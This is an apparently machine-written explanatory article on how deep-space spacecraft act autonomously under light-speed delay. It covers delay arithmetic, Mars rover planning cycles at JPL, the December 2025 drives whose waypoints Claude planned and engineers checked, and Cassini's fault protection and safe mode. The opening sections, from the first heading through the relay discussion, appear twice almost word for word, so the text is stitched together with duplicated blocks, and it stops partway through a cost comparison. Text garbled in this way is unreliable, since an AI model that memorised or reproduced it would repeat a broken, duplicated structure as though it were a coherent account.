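# How deep-space robots act on their own under light-speed delay, and what this shows about distant AI systems

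## Why can a distant spacecraft not be steered from Earth?

A deep-space robot is an uncrewed craft that works beyond the Moon, such as a rover on Mars, an orbiter at Jupiter or a probe leaving the solar system. The ground team, meaning the people and computers on Earth, plans the craft's work and commands it by radio. The team knows only what state the craft was in when its last signal left, and their instructions take more time to reach it. The delay is minutes at Mars and hours at the outer planets, so a craft may have to respond to a problem before anyone on Earth knows about it. Over several decades, and with some failures, engineers have worked out which decisions to leave to the craft. Their experience is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because copies of one AI system running too far apart to consult a common centre would face the same delay, and so far only spacecraft have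 operated under it.

### The arithmetic of delay

Radio waves travel at the speed of light, c (299,792 km per second), so the one-way light time to a craft at distance d is t = d/c. A craft that reports an event must wait at least the round-trip time, 2d/c, for an answer.

The table applies the formula to the planetary distances in IMCCE's *The Distances from the Planets to the Earth*, a list from the Paris Observatory, and to the distance of the probe Voyager 1 in NASA's *Mission Status*. Each planet has two rows because its distance from the Earth changes as the two circle the Sun at different speeds.

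| Target | Distance (million km) | One-way light time | Round-trip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon (average) | 0.384 | 1.3 s | 2.6 s |
| Mars, nearest | 55.65 | 3.1 min | 6.2 min |
| Mars, farthest | 399.58 | 22.2 min | 44.4 min |
| Jupiter, nearest | 591.97 | 32.9 min | 1 h 6 min |
| Jupiter, farthest | 965.52 | 53.7 min | 1 h 47 min |
| Saturn, nearest | 1,204.28 | 1 h 7 min | 2 h 14 min |
| Saturn, farthest | 1,652.48 | 1 h 32 min | 3 h 4 min |
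| Pluto, nearest | 4,293.37 | 3 h 59 min | 7 h 57 min |
| Pluto, farthest | 7,523.53 | 6 h 58 min | 13 h 57 min |
| Voyager 1, 18 November 2026 | 25,902 | 24 h | 48 h |

Delays on real missions are about what the speed of light predicts. Scripps News' *Space Is So Big, Even Speed-Of-Light Messaging Can Seem Slow* gives round trips of 2.7 seconds for the Apollo landings, 1 hour 36 minutes for the Jupiter orbiter Juno and close to nine hours for New Horizons, the probe that flew past Pluto in 2015. Its figure for Mars, up to 48 minutes, is a little high, since a round trip takes less than 45 minutes even at the maximum distance in NASA's archived *Mars Fact Sheet*, 401.3 million km.

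Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is the extreme case. At 2:16 a.m. Pacific time on 18 November 2026, it passed one light-day from Earth, the distance light covers in 24 hours. The signal it sent at that moment arrived a day later. It was only a carrier wave, the steady tone that normally carries data, because the science and engineering data had stopped some days before. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the Californian centre that runs the mission for NASA, confirmed the crossing from that tone and from trajectory calculations. *Voyager spacecraft on verge of passing major space milestone* (McCaffrey, 2026) quotes the example of a controller who says good morning to Voyager 1 at 8 a.m. on a Monday and gets the reply on Wednesday.

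### One metre at a time

Perseverance, a car-sized NASA rover, has been on Mars since February 2021. On 10 December 2025 it drove 246 metres in two and a half hours along a route that an AI model had planned on Earth, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Mars was then about 362 million km away, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. At the speed of light, a signal takes 1,208 seconds, or just over 20 minutes, to travel that far, so a driver on Earth would have waited at least 40 minutes to see the rover respond to a command.

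Suppose a driver on Earth had wanted to see a new picture before approving each metre. The 246 approvals, at 40.25 minutes each, would have meant about 165 hours of waiting. Rover teams count time in Martian days, or sols, which last 24 hours, 39 minutes and 35 seconds according to JPL's *Mars at a Glance*. The rover would have stood still for almost seven sols in order to drive for two and a half hours. The actual wait would have been longer, because this estimate leaves the driver no time to look at the pictures and assumes a radio link that is open day and night, which no Mars rover has.

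The total wait is the number of approvals multiplied by the round-trip time. The same 246 approvals would take under eleven minutes on the Moon, where Soviet crews drove the two Lunokhod rovers from Earth in the early 1970s. At Voyager 1's distance, the approvals would take 492 days. Planners cannot change the distance, so they cut the number of approvals. According to JPL, human drivers have for 28 years sketched a route as a string of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Waypoints are fixed places where the rover starts a new set of instructions. Stopping for approval before each 100-metre leg would have added two hours to the December drive. Instead, the team sends the whole route at once and learns the result afterwards.

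### What better relays could ease

Delay is easy to confuse with other troubles of long-distance radio, which have different causes and which money can reduce.

Scarce contact is one reason a distant spacecraft cannot be steered from Earth. NASA communicates with its craft at the Moon and beyond through the Deep Space Network, a set of large antennas at three sites. Many missions share the antennas, and a planet's rotation carries a lander out of view for part of each day. A craft can therefore exchange data with Earth only during scheduled periods called contact windows. Suzanne Dodd, the Voyager project manager, told NASA that her team listens to Voyager 1 every day and sends commands weekly. Unless the team can get extra antenna time, an instruction that misses one session waits seven days for the next, three and a half times the round-trip light-speed delay. More antennas would shorten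 that wait. At Mars, spacecraft called relay orbiters collect a rover's transmissions as they pass overhead and forward them to Earth, so a larger fleet of orbiters would give a rover more windows.

Data rates are low because the radio beam spreads out as it travels. The power that an antenna catches falls with the square of the distance, and NASA (2011) explains that the network must detect signals as weak as a millionth of a trillionth of a watt. The receiver can tell the bits of a faint signal apart only if they are sent slowly. A complete picture of Pluto therefore arrives later than the nine-hour round trip would suggest, because its bits keep arriving after the first. Voyager 1 transmits at 160 bits per second (NDTV, *New Year, New Milestone*, 2026), so one megabyte takes nearly 14 hours to send. A stronger transmitter, a bigger dish or a relay closer to the craft would shorten those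 14 hours, but not the 24 hours that each bit spends in flight.

The Sun also blocks or garbles the link to Mars for about two weeks roughly every 26 months, when Mars passes behind it as seen from Earth. This alignment is called solar conjunction. Slower transmission helps somewhat. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) modelled a Mars link that normally works at 64 kilobits per second. At conjunction the link received only about 70 per cent of the power it needed, and cutting the rate to 4 kilobits per second restored it with a wide margin. This is a calculation about signal strength, and I would not draw broader conclusions from it.

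## Why can a distant spacecraft not be steered from Earth?

A deep-space robot is an uncrewed craft that works beyond the Moon, such as a rover on Mars, an orbiter at Jupiter or a probe leaving the solar system. The ground team, made up of people and their computers on Earth, plans the craft's work and commands it by radio but never has a live view of it. The team knows the craft's state only as of the moment its last signal left, and the team's instructions reach it later still. The lag is minutes at Mars and hours at the outer planets, so a craft in trouble may have to act before anyone on Earth knows of the trouble. Over several decades, and with some failures, engineers have worked out which decisions to leave to the craft. Their experience is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because copies of one AI system running too far apart to consult a common centre would face the same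 lag.

### The arithmetic of delay

Radio waves travel at the speed of light, c, which is 299,792 km per second. The one-way light time to a craft at distance d is t = d/c. After reporting an event, the craft must wait at least the round-trip time, 2d/c, for an answer.

The table applies the formula to the planetary distances in IMCCE's *The Distances from the Planets to the Earth*, a list from the Paris Observatory, and to the distance to the Voyager 1 probe in NASA's *Mission Status*. Each planet has two rows because it and the Earth circle the Sun at different speeds, so the distance between them changes.

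| Target | Distance (million km) | One-way light time | Round-trip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon (average) | 0.384 | 1.3 s | 2.6 s |
| Mars, nearest | 55.65 | 3.1 min | 6.2 min |
| Mars, farthest | 399.58 | 22.2 min | 44.4 min |
| Jupiter, nearest | 591.97 | 32.9 min | 1 h 6 min |
| Jupiter, farthest | 965.52 | 53.7 min | 1 h 47 min |
| Saturn, nearest | 1,204.28 | 1 h 7 min | 2 h 14 min |
| Saturn, farthest | 1,652.48 | 1 h 32 min | 3 h 4 min |
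| Pluto, nearest | 4,293.37 | 3 h 59 min | 7 h 57 min |
| Pluto, farthest | 7,523.53 | 6 h 58 min | 13 h 57 min |
| Voyager 1, 18 November 2026 | 25,902 | 24 h | 48 h |

Signal delays on real missions are consistent with the spacecraft's distances from Earth. Scripps News' *Space Is So Big, Even Speed-Of-Light Messaging Can Seem Slow* gives round trips of 2.7 seconds for the Apollo landings, 1 hour 36 minutes for the Jupiter orbiter Juno and close to nine hours for New Horizons, which flew past Pluto in 2015. Its figure for Mars, up to 48 minutes, is a little high, because a round trip takes less than 45 minutes even at the maximum distance of 401.3 million km listed in NASA's archived *Mars Fact Sheet*.

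Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is the extreme case. It passed one light-day from Earth, the distance light covers in 24 hours, at 2:16 a.m. Pacific time on 18 November 2026. The signal that left the probe at the crossing arrived a day later. It was only a carrier wave, the steady tone on which data normally rides, because the science and engineering data had stopped some days before. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the Californian centre that runs the mission for NASA, confirmed the milestone from that tone and from trajectory calculations. *Voyager spacecraft on verge of passing major space milestone* (McCaffrey, 2026) gives the example of a controller who wishes Voyager 1 good morning at eight on a Monday and gets the reply on Wednesday.

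### One metre at a time

A short drive on Mars shows how the delay affects steering. On 10 December 2025, Perseverance, a car-sized NASA rover that has been on Mars since February 2021, drove 246 metres in two and a half hours along a route that an AI model had planned on Earth, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Mars was then about 362 million km away, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. At the speed of light, a signal takes 1,208 seconds to travel that distance, or just over 20 minutes one way and about 40 minutes for the round trip.

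If a driver on Earth had wanted to see a fresh picture before approving each metre, the drive would have needed 246 approvals at 40.25 minutes each, or about 165 hours of waiting. Rover teams count time in sols, or Martian days, which last 24 hours, 39 minutes and 35 seconds according to JPL's *Mars at a Glance*. The rover would have stood still for almost seven sols to drive for two and a half hours. The actual wait would have been even longer, because this estimate leaves the driver no time to look at the pictures and assumes a radio link that is open day and night, which no Mars rover has.

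The total wait is the number of approvals multiplied by the round-trip time. On the Moon, the wait for the same 246 approvals would be under eleven minutes, and Soviet crews drove the two Lunokhod rovers there from Earth in the early 1970s. At Voyager 1's distance, the wait would be 492 days. Planners cannot change the distance, so they cut the number of approvals. According to JPL, human drivers have for the past 28 years sketched routes as a series of waypoints, fixed places where the rover starts a new set of instructions, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Stopping for approval before each 100-metre leg would have added two hours to the December drive. Instead, the team sends the whole route at once and learns the result afterwards.

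### What better relays could ease

Delay is easy to confuse with other troubles of long-distance radio, which have different causes and which better equipment can reduce.

Scarce contact also limits control from Earth. NASA communicates with its craft at the Moon and beyond through the Deep Space Network, which has large antennas at three sites around the world. Many missions share the antennas, and a planet's rotation carries a lander out of view for part of each day. A craft can therefore exchange data with Earth only during scheduled periods called contact windows. Suzanne Dodd, the Voyager project manager, told NASA that her team listens to Voyager 1 every day and sends commands weekly. Unless the team can get extra antenna time, an instruction that misses one session must wait seven days for the next, three and a half times as long as a signal takes to reach the craft and return. More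 antennas would shorten that wait. At Mars, spacecraft called relay orbiters collect a rover's transmissions at short range as they pass overhead and forward them to Earth. More orbiters would give a rover more contact windows.

Data rates are low because the radio beam spreads out as it travels. The power an antenna receives falls with the square of the distance, and the Deep Space Network must detect signals as weak as a millionth of a trillionth of a watt (NASA, 2011). A faint signal has to carry its bits slowly for the receiver to tell them apart. A full picture of Pluto therefore takes longer to arrive than the nine-hour round trip, because bits keep arriving after the first one. Voyager 1 transmits at 160 bits per second, according to NDTV's *New Year, New Milestone* (2026), so one megabyte takes nearly 14 hours to send. A stronger transmitter, a bigger dish or a relay closer to the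 craft would shorten the 14 hours, but each bit would still take 24 hours to reach Earth.

About every 26 months, Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, and the Sun blocks or garbles the link for about two weeks. This alignment is called solar conjunction. Slower transmission helps somewhat. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) models a Mars link that works at 64 kilobits per second in ordinary conditions. At conjunction, the modelled link received only about 70 per cent of the power it needed, but cutting the rate to 4 kilobits per second restored it with a wide margin. This calculation of signal strength does not settle whether a team should trust a command that has passed through the charged gas near the Sun, and in practice teams hold most commands back until the alignment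 is over.

A relay on Earth's orbit, 60 degrees ahead of the planet, would end the blackout because it would have a clear line to both Earth and Mars throughout conjunction. But the signal would travel along two sides of a triangle, about 100 million km farther than the direct line, and would arrive between five and six minutes later each way. No relay, wherever it is placed, can bring an answer back sooner than 2d/c, the round-trip light time along the direct line.

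### How fast things change

A long signal delay becomes a problem when a situation changes faster than commands can arrive. Each Voyager loses only about 4 watts of power a year, so a two-day round trip does no harm. Earlier in 2026, according to NASA, engineers turned off three devices on Voyager 1 and replaced them with three that use less power, a risky step that they could take at their own pace. A fault can be more urgent. Northwestern University's *Communications System*, a guide to the NASA test craft Deep Space 1, explains that scientists on Earth might know several ways to fix a fault, but all of them might be useless by the time the command arrived. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* applies the same idea to law and government, where an order from a distant capital can also arrive after the facts have changed.

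So the useful comparison is between the speed of the situation and the round-trip time. Let T be the time from the start of an event to the last moment at which an action would still help. Earth can handle the event only if

T > 2d/c + w + s + h

where w is the wait for a contact window, s the time it takes to transmit the data and h the time people need to think. Better equipment and better staffing shrink w, s and h. The term 2d/c is a floor.

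de Curtò and colleagues start from this same ratio of delay to event speed, but the score they build, which runs from 0 for a craft that Earth can supervise to 1 for one that must be fully autonomous, leaves the events out. It is log₁₀(τ + 1)/5, with a ceiling of 1, where τ is the round-trip time in seconds. One consequence is visible in their own results: a set of navigation satellites at Mars and a landing on Mars both score 0.585, although the landing is over in seven minutes. Voyager 1, with a τ of 172,800 seconds, would hit the ceiling. Yet Voyager 1 is the craft that engineers have repaired from Earth with great patience. Distance alone is a poor guide to how much a machine must decide for itself.

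The Voyager 1 repair shows the kind of decision that Earth can make. In November 2023 a failed memory chip corrupted about 3 per cent of the memory in the computer that prepares the probe's data for transmission. Engineers moved the affected code to working parts of the memory, sent the new version across 24 billion km and had readable data on 20 April 2024, according to Space Daily's *In late 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data from interstellar space* (2026). A round trip took 45 hours, so five months allowed time for about eighty of them. The repair worked because the probe stayed powered and kept its antenna pointed at Earth on its own during that time.

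Time is not always enough, though. The ground team learned on 14 November 2026 that Voyager 1 had stopped sending data again, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026). The cause was still unknown when Hackaday's *Voyager 1 Stops Sending Data, Reaches One Light-Day From Earth* (2026) appeared on 25 November. The engineers can take weeks over this fault if they need to, but they lack information, because a carrier wave shows little more than that the transmitter is working.

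Other events happen too fast for controllers on Earth to respond to, but are easy to foresee. New Horizons could not wait nine hours for instructions during its pass by Pluto, but astronomers knew long beforehand when the pass would happen and where the planet would be. In such cases, the ground team decides in advance what the craft should do and stores the decision on board as a command sequence, a list of timed or conditional instructions. The flight software, the programs that run on the craft's computers and operate its hardware, then carries out these instructions, which work to the extent that the forecast was accurate.

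That leaves events that are both fast and hard to foresee, such as a gust during a landing or a rock that no orbital photograph showed. For these, the ground team has to give the craft onboard autonomy, the ability to choose an action from its own measurements without a new command. The team also limits which actions the craft may choose, and the decisions within those limits are the craft's delegated authority.

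A single drive can contain all three arrangements. Perseverance's team on Earth decides where the rover should go, and has time to do so because the terrain won't change overnight. The team stores the waypoints in advance. Between waypoints, the rover's AutoNav system steers around obstacles on its own, though Anthropic notes that it works only from the rover's viewpoint and cannot plan far ahead. If AutoNav finds no safe path, the rover can stop, and it can usually wait hours or days for the team to decide what to do. A lander cannot stop halfway down, so landing requires much more delegation than driving, even on the same planet at the same distance from Earth.

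## How do controllers command a machine they cannot watch?

A Mars rover spends most of its time following a list of instructions that people on Earth wrote while it was in sleep mode. They write each list after seeing the results of the previous one. *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016) examines this routine on Curiosity, the NASA rover that landed in August 2012. It draws on plans, reports and rover data from three science campaigns in 2014 and 2015, 67 sols in all, and on 13 interviews with the people who ran the rover.

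### One planning cycle

The cycle begins with a relay orbiter's pass over the rover, usually in the Martian afternoon. Only data that reach Earth before the team's next shift can affect the next plan. The team calls the last pass that meets this deadline the decisional pass, and arranges the rover's day around it. On sol 780, Curiosity studied the rocks where it stood, drove, and then photographed its new surroundings, all before the decisional pass. The team needed those photographs to choose the next targets and route. They also avoided driving after the pass, because the rover would then no longer have been where it took the photographs.

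Engineers first check the rover's health and whether it finished its last plan. Scientists then choose what to photograph or measure. They start from a skeleton plan, prepared by a separate group that looks about a week ahead, which lists the sol's main aim, the contact windows, and how much energy, time and data the activities may use. Scientists and engineers fill in their own parts, then meet to check whether the combined plan fits these limits and cut whatever doesn't. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021) describe hundreds of operators with overlapping objectives who must agree on a plan within a fixed period and often revise it along the way.

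Once the team has agreed on the activities, it writes the command sequences. For a drive, this includes deciding how much risk the rover may take. Human planners set no-go zones, time limits, and limits on wheel slip, suspension angle and motor current, according to *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024). They have to choose these limits from pictures, before the rover has driven on that ground.

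The team then simulates the sequences and checks them against the flight rules, which set out how operators may use the rover. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perseverance had about 800 of these rules when it landed in 2021, and that software could check only about 60. People did much of the rest of the checking by hand. The team approves the commands at a final meeting, then sends them directly from Earth to the rover in the Martian morning. On sol 780, the new plan took over at 10:00 local time and ran until 10:00 the next sol. Results came back through the orbiters, which offer three to five passes a sol, and the cycle started again.

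Soon after Curiosity landed, the planning part of this cycle took 16 hours, split between two shifts. By 2015, practice and better software had cut it to 9.5 hours. The team gets only one turn per sol mainly because of this planning work and the wait for contact windows, since a signal's round trip to Mars takes far less time. If the team misses the morning window, the rover goes without its new plan, so planners include only the activities they can write and check in time.

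### When the two clocks disagree

The arrangement works best when people plan during the Martian night, but a sol is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day. A team that starts at 8:00 one day must start at 8:40 the next, and its start time moves all the way around the clock in a little over a month. This schedule exhausts people, and the Curiosity team, like the teams of the two rovers that landed in 2004, kept it up for only the first three months after landing.

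After that, the team worked in the daytime on Earth and accepted that its hours would often be out of step with the rover's day. For example, the rover's end-of-day data might reach Earth at 5 p.m. on Monday, with the next chance to send commands at 11 a.m. on Tuesday. A 9.5-hour shift that starts at 8 a.m. on Tuesday ends at 5:30 p.m., six and a half hours too late. The new plan has to wait for Wednesday's window, and the rover spends the sol in between on work the team planned before seeing the latest data.

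Planners call this a restricted sol. The rover can still measure the weather or take survey pictures, but the team usually doesn't let it drive, because a drive would make the data already on Earth useless for planning the next step. Restricted sols made up 41 per cent of the Curiosity mission, according to *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2017).

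The effect on the science was large. At Pahrump Hills, the first of the three campaigns, seven of the nine planning shifts fell in a restricted period. On five of the campaign's 19 sols, the rover could do little for the campaign because it had driven somewhere new and nobody had yet seen where it was. The second campaign, Artist's Drive, had only four restricted shifts out of 20. Gaines and colleagues attribute the difference largely to luck, because Pahrump Hills happened to begin as a restricted period was starting and Artist's Drive just after one had ended.

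Weekends cause a similar loss, because the team has to write commands for several sols in one shift. Curiosity's computer was awake 12 per cent less per sol in two-sol plans than in single-sol plans, and 15 per cent less in three-sol plans. The rover had the energy to do more, but the team didn't have time to write and check the extra commands.

### Master and submaster sequences

Curiosity's commands for a sol had two main layers. A master sequence controlled the whole sol. It woke the computer, started each block of work at a fixed time, stopped any block that ran too long, and shut the computer down. A submaster sequence controlled one block, such as the photography before a drive, and called the more detailed sequences for the cameras and other instruments.

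Each block included some spare time, called margin, in case the work ran a little late. At the end of the margin, a set of commands called a clean-up stopped anything still running and put the instruments back in a known state. The clean-up always ran as scheduled, so a rover that finished its work early had to wait for it before moving on. Perseverance landed with the same basic structure and one improvement. On earlier rovers, a clean-up stopped every running sequence except the master, but on Perseverance it stopped only the sequences in its own block, so that blocks could overlap.

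The fixed times make the rover's day easier to predict. The team on Earth can work out what the rover should be doing at 2 p.m., and one slow camera doesn't delay everything after it.

Engineers can also write conditional sequences, which choose between actions according to what the rover finds. These take longer to develop and check. Each either-or choice can double the number of possible outcomes, so three choices could leave the team with eight versions of the sol to examine. Perseverance's planners do not let a whole sol branch this way because, as Hazelrig and colleagues explain, the team has time to plan and sequence only a limited amount of science each day. The rover will not, for example, drill on a sol planned for driving.

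Perseverance worked under a master sequence until October 2023, when its Onboard Planner took over routine scheduling. As of March 2025, the team still used a master sequence for software updates and after the rover entered safe mode, the minimal state in which a spacecraft with a problem waits for instructions.

### Software for the planners

Computers have been taking over parts of the planning on Earth for more than twenty years. Planners for the 2004 rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, used a program called MAPGEN for most of the mission. They entered constraints on the activities, and a planning engine from NASA's Ames Research Center helped build a schedule that met them. The interface for the 2008 Phoenix lander was the forerunner of Curiosity's MSLICE, which added an adviser for planners because users of the earlier tools had asked for one.

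Perseverance's planners enter activities and constraints in a program called COCPIT. A second program, Copilot, works out when the rover must wake, sleep and run its heaters, and a third helps users understand the scheduler's behaviour. A simulator runs a version of the rover's flight software, so a test on Earth resembles what will happen on Mars. By March 2025, the average shift for planning a single sol (Martian day) was under six hours, partly because the Onboard Planner was making some decisions on Mars.

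### What it costs not to know

Planners have to estimate how long each activity will take. A camera may need extra time to focus or compress a picture, and a drive takes longer over rough ground. If an activity runs past its limit, the rover may cancel the next one and anything that depends on it, and the team then has to work out where the plan failed. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) reports that planners make their time estimates long enough that this happens in fewer than one plan in 100.

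This is a strict standard, and it gets stricter as the plan gets longer. If each of n activities has a chance p of overrunning, independently of the others, the chance of at least one overrun is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To keep the chance of any overrun below 1 per cent in a plan with three activities, each activity may overrun in no more than about one plan in 300. With ten activities, the limit is about one in 1,000. Planners must therefore allow time for delays that almost never happen. On Curiosity, the submasters finished more than 20 per cent early on average.

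The three-activity example below shows how the time is used. The start and clean-up times come from a sample master sequence in a JPL talk on Perseverance's ground software (2025). The talk also gives an expected 53 minutes for the remote science, which means observations from a distance with the instruments on the mast. The times for the drive and the imaging are assumptions, each 20 per cent shorter than the time allowed.

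| Activity | Start | Clean-up starts | Time allowed | Time needed | Idle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote science | 11:54:30 | 13:05:38 | 71 min | 53 min | 18 min |
| Drive | 13:12:34 | 15:10:21 | 118 min | 94 min | 24 min |
| Post-drive imaging | 15:19:50 | 15:53:54 | 34 min | 27 min | 7 min |
| Total | | | 223 min | 174 min | 49 min |

The rover is awake but idle for 49 minutes. The clean-ups take another 22 minutes, although on this sol there is nothing to clean up. If each activity could start when the last one ended, and the clean-ups ran only when needed, the computer could shut down about 70 minutes sooner.

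Now suppose the rover hits soft sand and the drive needs 125 minutes. The master sequence stops it after 118, so the rover ends up seven minutes' drive short of its goal. It had sat idle for 18 minutes before the drive, but a fixed schedule can't add that time to the drive.

Removing the margin would be worse. If planners allowed only a typical duration for each activity, and each one overran half the time, seven sols in eight would have at least one overrun. So the margin is sensible as long as start times are fixed. To remove most of it, the team would have to let the start times move, which means leaving some scheduling to the rover.

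Heating adds to the waste. Motors and camera electronics must be warm before the rover can use them safely, so planners predict how cold they will be and start the heaters early enough to be sure. The heaters then hold the temperature until the work is over. According to JPL, Curiosity's data showed that over-cautious heating predictions caused idle time. Caution about energy can also force planners to drop work. On sol 1170, according to a JPL presentation, they had to drop one activity of Curiosity's mineral laboratory and cut back some weather measurements because the predicted battery charge would otherwise have fallen too low.

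Gaines and colleagues estimated how much more work Curiosity could have done with its unused energy and waking time during three campaigns. They found 72 hours at Pahrump Hills, 62 at Artist's Drive and 70 at Marias Pass, or about three hours per sol. Padding accounts for only part of this, since the team often lacked the staff hours to plan more work anyway.

The team also lost time because it didn't know the terrain. Five of the 12 drives at Artist's Drive were shorter than they could have been because ridges hid the ground ahead, and worries about wheel wear made the team reluctant to let the rover navigate unseen ground on its own. On sol 963, the rover's navigation software classed a large rock as a hazard and ended the drive early. The team usually had to replan a drive that ended this way and spend another sol on it.

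### The drives that Claude planned

In December 2025, JPL gave one job in this cycle, choosing waypoints, to Anthropic's Claude, an AI model that can interpret images as well as text. Claude chose the waypoints for two Perseverance drives, one of 210 metres on 8 December and the 246-metre drive of 10 December. Choosing a route calls for caution because a rover can get stuck permanently, as Spirit did when it drove into a sand trap in 2009.

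According to JPL, Claude worked from maps of the terrain's slope and photographs taken by HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples and drew a continuous path between the hazards. Anthropic says JPL's engineers first supplied data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a route, reviewed and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which dates from the 2004 rovers.

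Engineers then ran the commands through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. The test covered the rover's predicted positions, possible hazards along the route and whether the commands would work with the flight software. Perseverance's team uses this simulation every day, so the AI's route had to pass the same check as human-drawn routes. The number of variables measures the simulation's detail, not how many dangers the engineers ruled out, and no simulation can reveal an obstacle that is missing from its terrain data.

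People also reviewed the route and changed it slightly. At one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital photographs did, and the rover drivers divided the route more precisely there. According to Anthropic, Claude had not seen those pictures, which seems to conflict with JPL's statement that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners. Anthropic's account is more specific, and if it is right, the drives were not an even comparison between Claude and a human driver. Two successful drives are also too few to show how often such routes would need correcting.

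Anthropic, which makes Claude, also reports that the engineers estimate it will cut route-planning time in half. Neither account gives measured times. Even if the estimate is right, the whole shift would shrink by much less than half, because planning the route is only one of its tasks. If route planning took two hours of a six-hour shift, halving that time would shorten the shift by at most one hour. That could still help, because a shorter shift means fewer restricted sols.

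Some press coverage overstated Claude's role. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* (2026) reported that the model had both planned and executed the route. But Claude only planned it, on Earth, before the commands were sent. Perseverance carried them out with the software it already had, including AutoNav. The demonstration automated part of the ground team's work but did not expand what the rover could decide on its own. If the rover had met trouble on 10 December, a correction from Claude would have arrived no sooner than one from a human driver. Matt Wallace, who manages JPL's exploration systems office, described intelligent systems aboard rovers and helicopters as a future possibility.

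## What does a spacecraft do when something goes wrong and Earth cannot help in time?

NASA's Cassini, which reached Saturn in 2004, used helium gas to pressurise its main engine's fuel tanks. If a valve had stuck open while the gas was flowing in, the pressure could have become dangerous very quickly. Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, points out that the damage might have happened before the pressure reading reached Earth, because a signal took well over an hour to arrive and a round trip took about three. Engineers prepare for such events with fault protection, the onboard software and hardware that detect failures and respond to them.

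According to Morgan, a JPL spacecraft should handle a fault by itself only if a response from Earth would be impractical or too late. The ground team handles all other faults. Even after the craft has acted, the team still works out what went wrong and returns the craft to normal operation.

### From a retry to a spare part

Fault protection starts with monitors, small programs that compare a measurement with a limit. A single reading beyond the limit is often not enough to set off a response. Many monitors wait for several bad readings in a row, so that a momentary glitch doesn't switch off a healthy instrument. But they can't wait too long. If p is the time needed to detect and confirm a fault, and r the time the response takes, designers need

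p + r < T

where T is, as before, the time in which an action would still help.

Cassini's power switches show how small a response can be. The craft had 192 electronic switches, and cosmic rays sometimes tripped one. During the flight, the ground team wrote software that checked one switch per second and acted if it found the same switch tripped on three passes in a row. Three passes over all the switches take 9.6 minutes, far less than the three hours a signal needs for a round trip. If the tripped switch fed the plasma instrument, for example, the software recorded the event, commanded the switch off and turned on a heater to keep the instrument warm. The rest of the craft could carry on with its sequence. Cassini's switches had tripped 33 times by the time Morgan wrote.

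If a local fix fails, the craft can switch to a spare unit, and if the problem is serious enough, it also enters safe mode. In September 2007, a cosmic ray turned off the amplifier for Cassini's radio transmitter. The amplifier's fault protection ran three times, and the craft switched to its spare amplifier and entered safe mode.

Power failures need a separate response, because safe mode is software that the main computer can't run without electricity. If the voltage on Cassini dropped suddenly, the power system itself isolated the three generators, cut off all non-essential equipment, restored the voltage and turned the essential equipment back on. Once the main computer was working again, it reconnected the healthy generators and started safe mode.

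Engineers have to set limits tight enough to catch a fault before it does damage, but loose enough to avoid too many false alarms. In its design rules for spacecraft, JPL (2025) tells them to have the craft respond to readings that indicate a threat to the craft or its mission, not to readings that are merely unexpected. It treats false alarms as inevitable, so a response must do no serious harm when nothing is wrong. JPL also calls for a safety net against broad losses, such as loss of power, pointing or commands from Earth, whatever the cause, so designers don't have to foresee every fault. Remote Agent, software that NASA tested in 1999, went further and diagnosed faults using a model of the craft.

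### Safe mode, step by step

When a spacecraft enters safe mode, its software first stops the command sequence, because the sequence may have caused the problem and its next instruction was written for a working craft. The software then shuts off everything the craft doesn't need to survive, so that the craft uses less power than it produces. It also rotates the craft so that nothing should overheat or freeze, and puts the hardware into a safe state.

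Next, the craft has to make itself reachable. It usually switches to a low-gain antenna, which has a wide beam and so doesn't need accurate pointing. Cassini's safe mode turned the craft's large dish towards the Sun, which is much easier to find than Earth. Seen from Saturn, Earth is never more than about 6.5 degrees from the Sun, so this also pointed the dish roughly at Earth.

The wide beam makes communication slow. In safe mode, Cassini sent 5 bits per second, so a status report of 1,000 characters would have taken about 27 minutes. This was tolerable on the way to Saturn, when the team had allowed two weeks for a recovery. But once in orbit, Cassini needed three course corrections on each loop around the planet, and a two-week stop could have sent it off its planned path. The team therefore added another response, which ran an hour after safe mode began and switched to the large dish.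 This raised the rate to 1,896 bits per second, at which the same report would have taken four seconds.

After that, the craft waits. JPL says a safe state must typically last 14 days, based on the interval between contacts. During this time, fault protection must still be able to deal with another fault. JPL also warns that commands sent before the ground team understands what happened could do more harm than good.

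Spacecraft default to staying alive and reachable because designers can't write a fix for every fault in advance. If a craft has power, a tolerable temperature and a working radio, people on Earth have time to find one. The craft can even survive their mistakes, as long as they can still correct them. So under JPL's rules, finding and isolating the fault is not enough if the craft is still using up its fuel or can't receive commands.

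Stopping also tends to be cheap compared with losing the craft. Suppose that stopping costs S, and that carrying on has a probability q of causing a much larger loss, L. Stopping is the better choice when

qL > S

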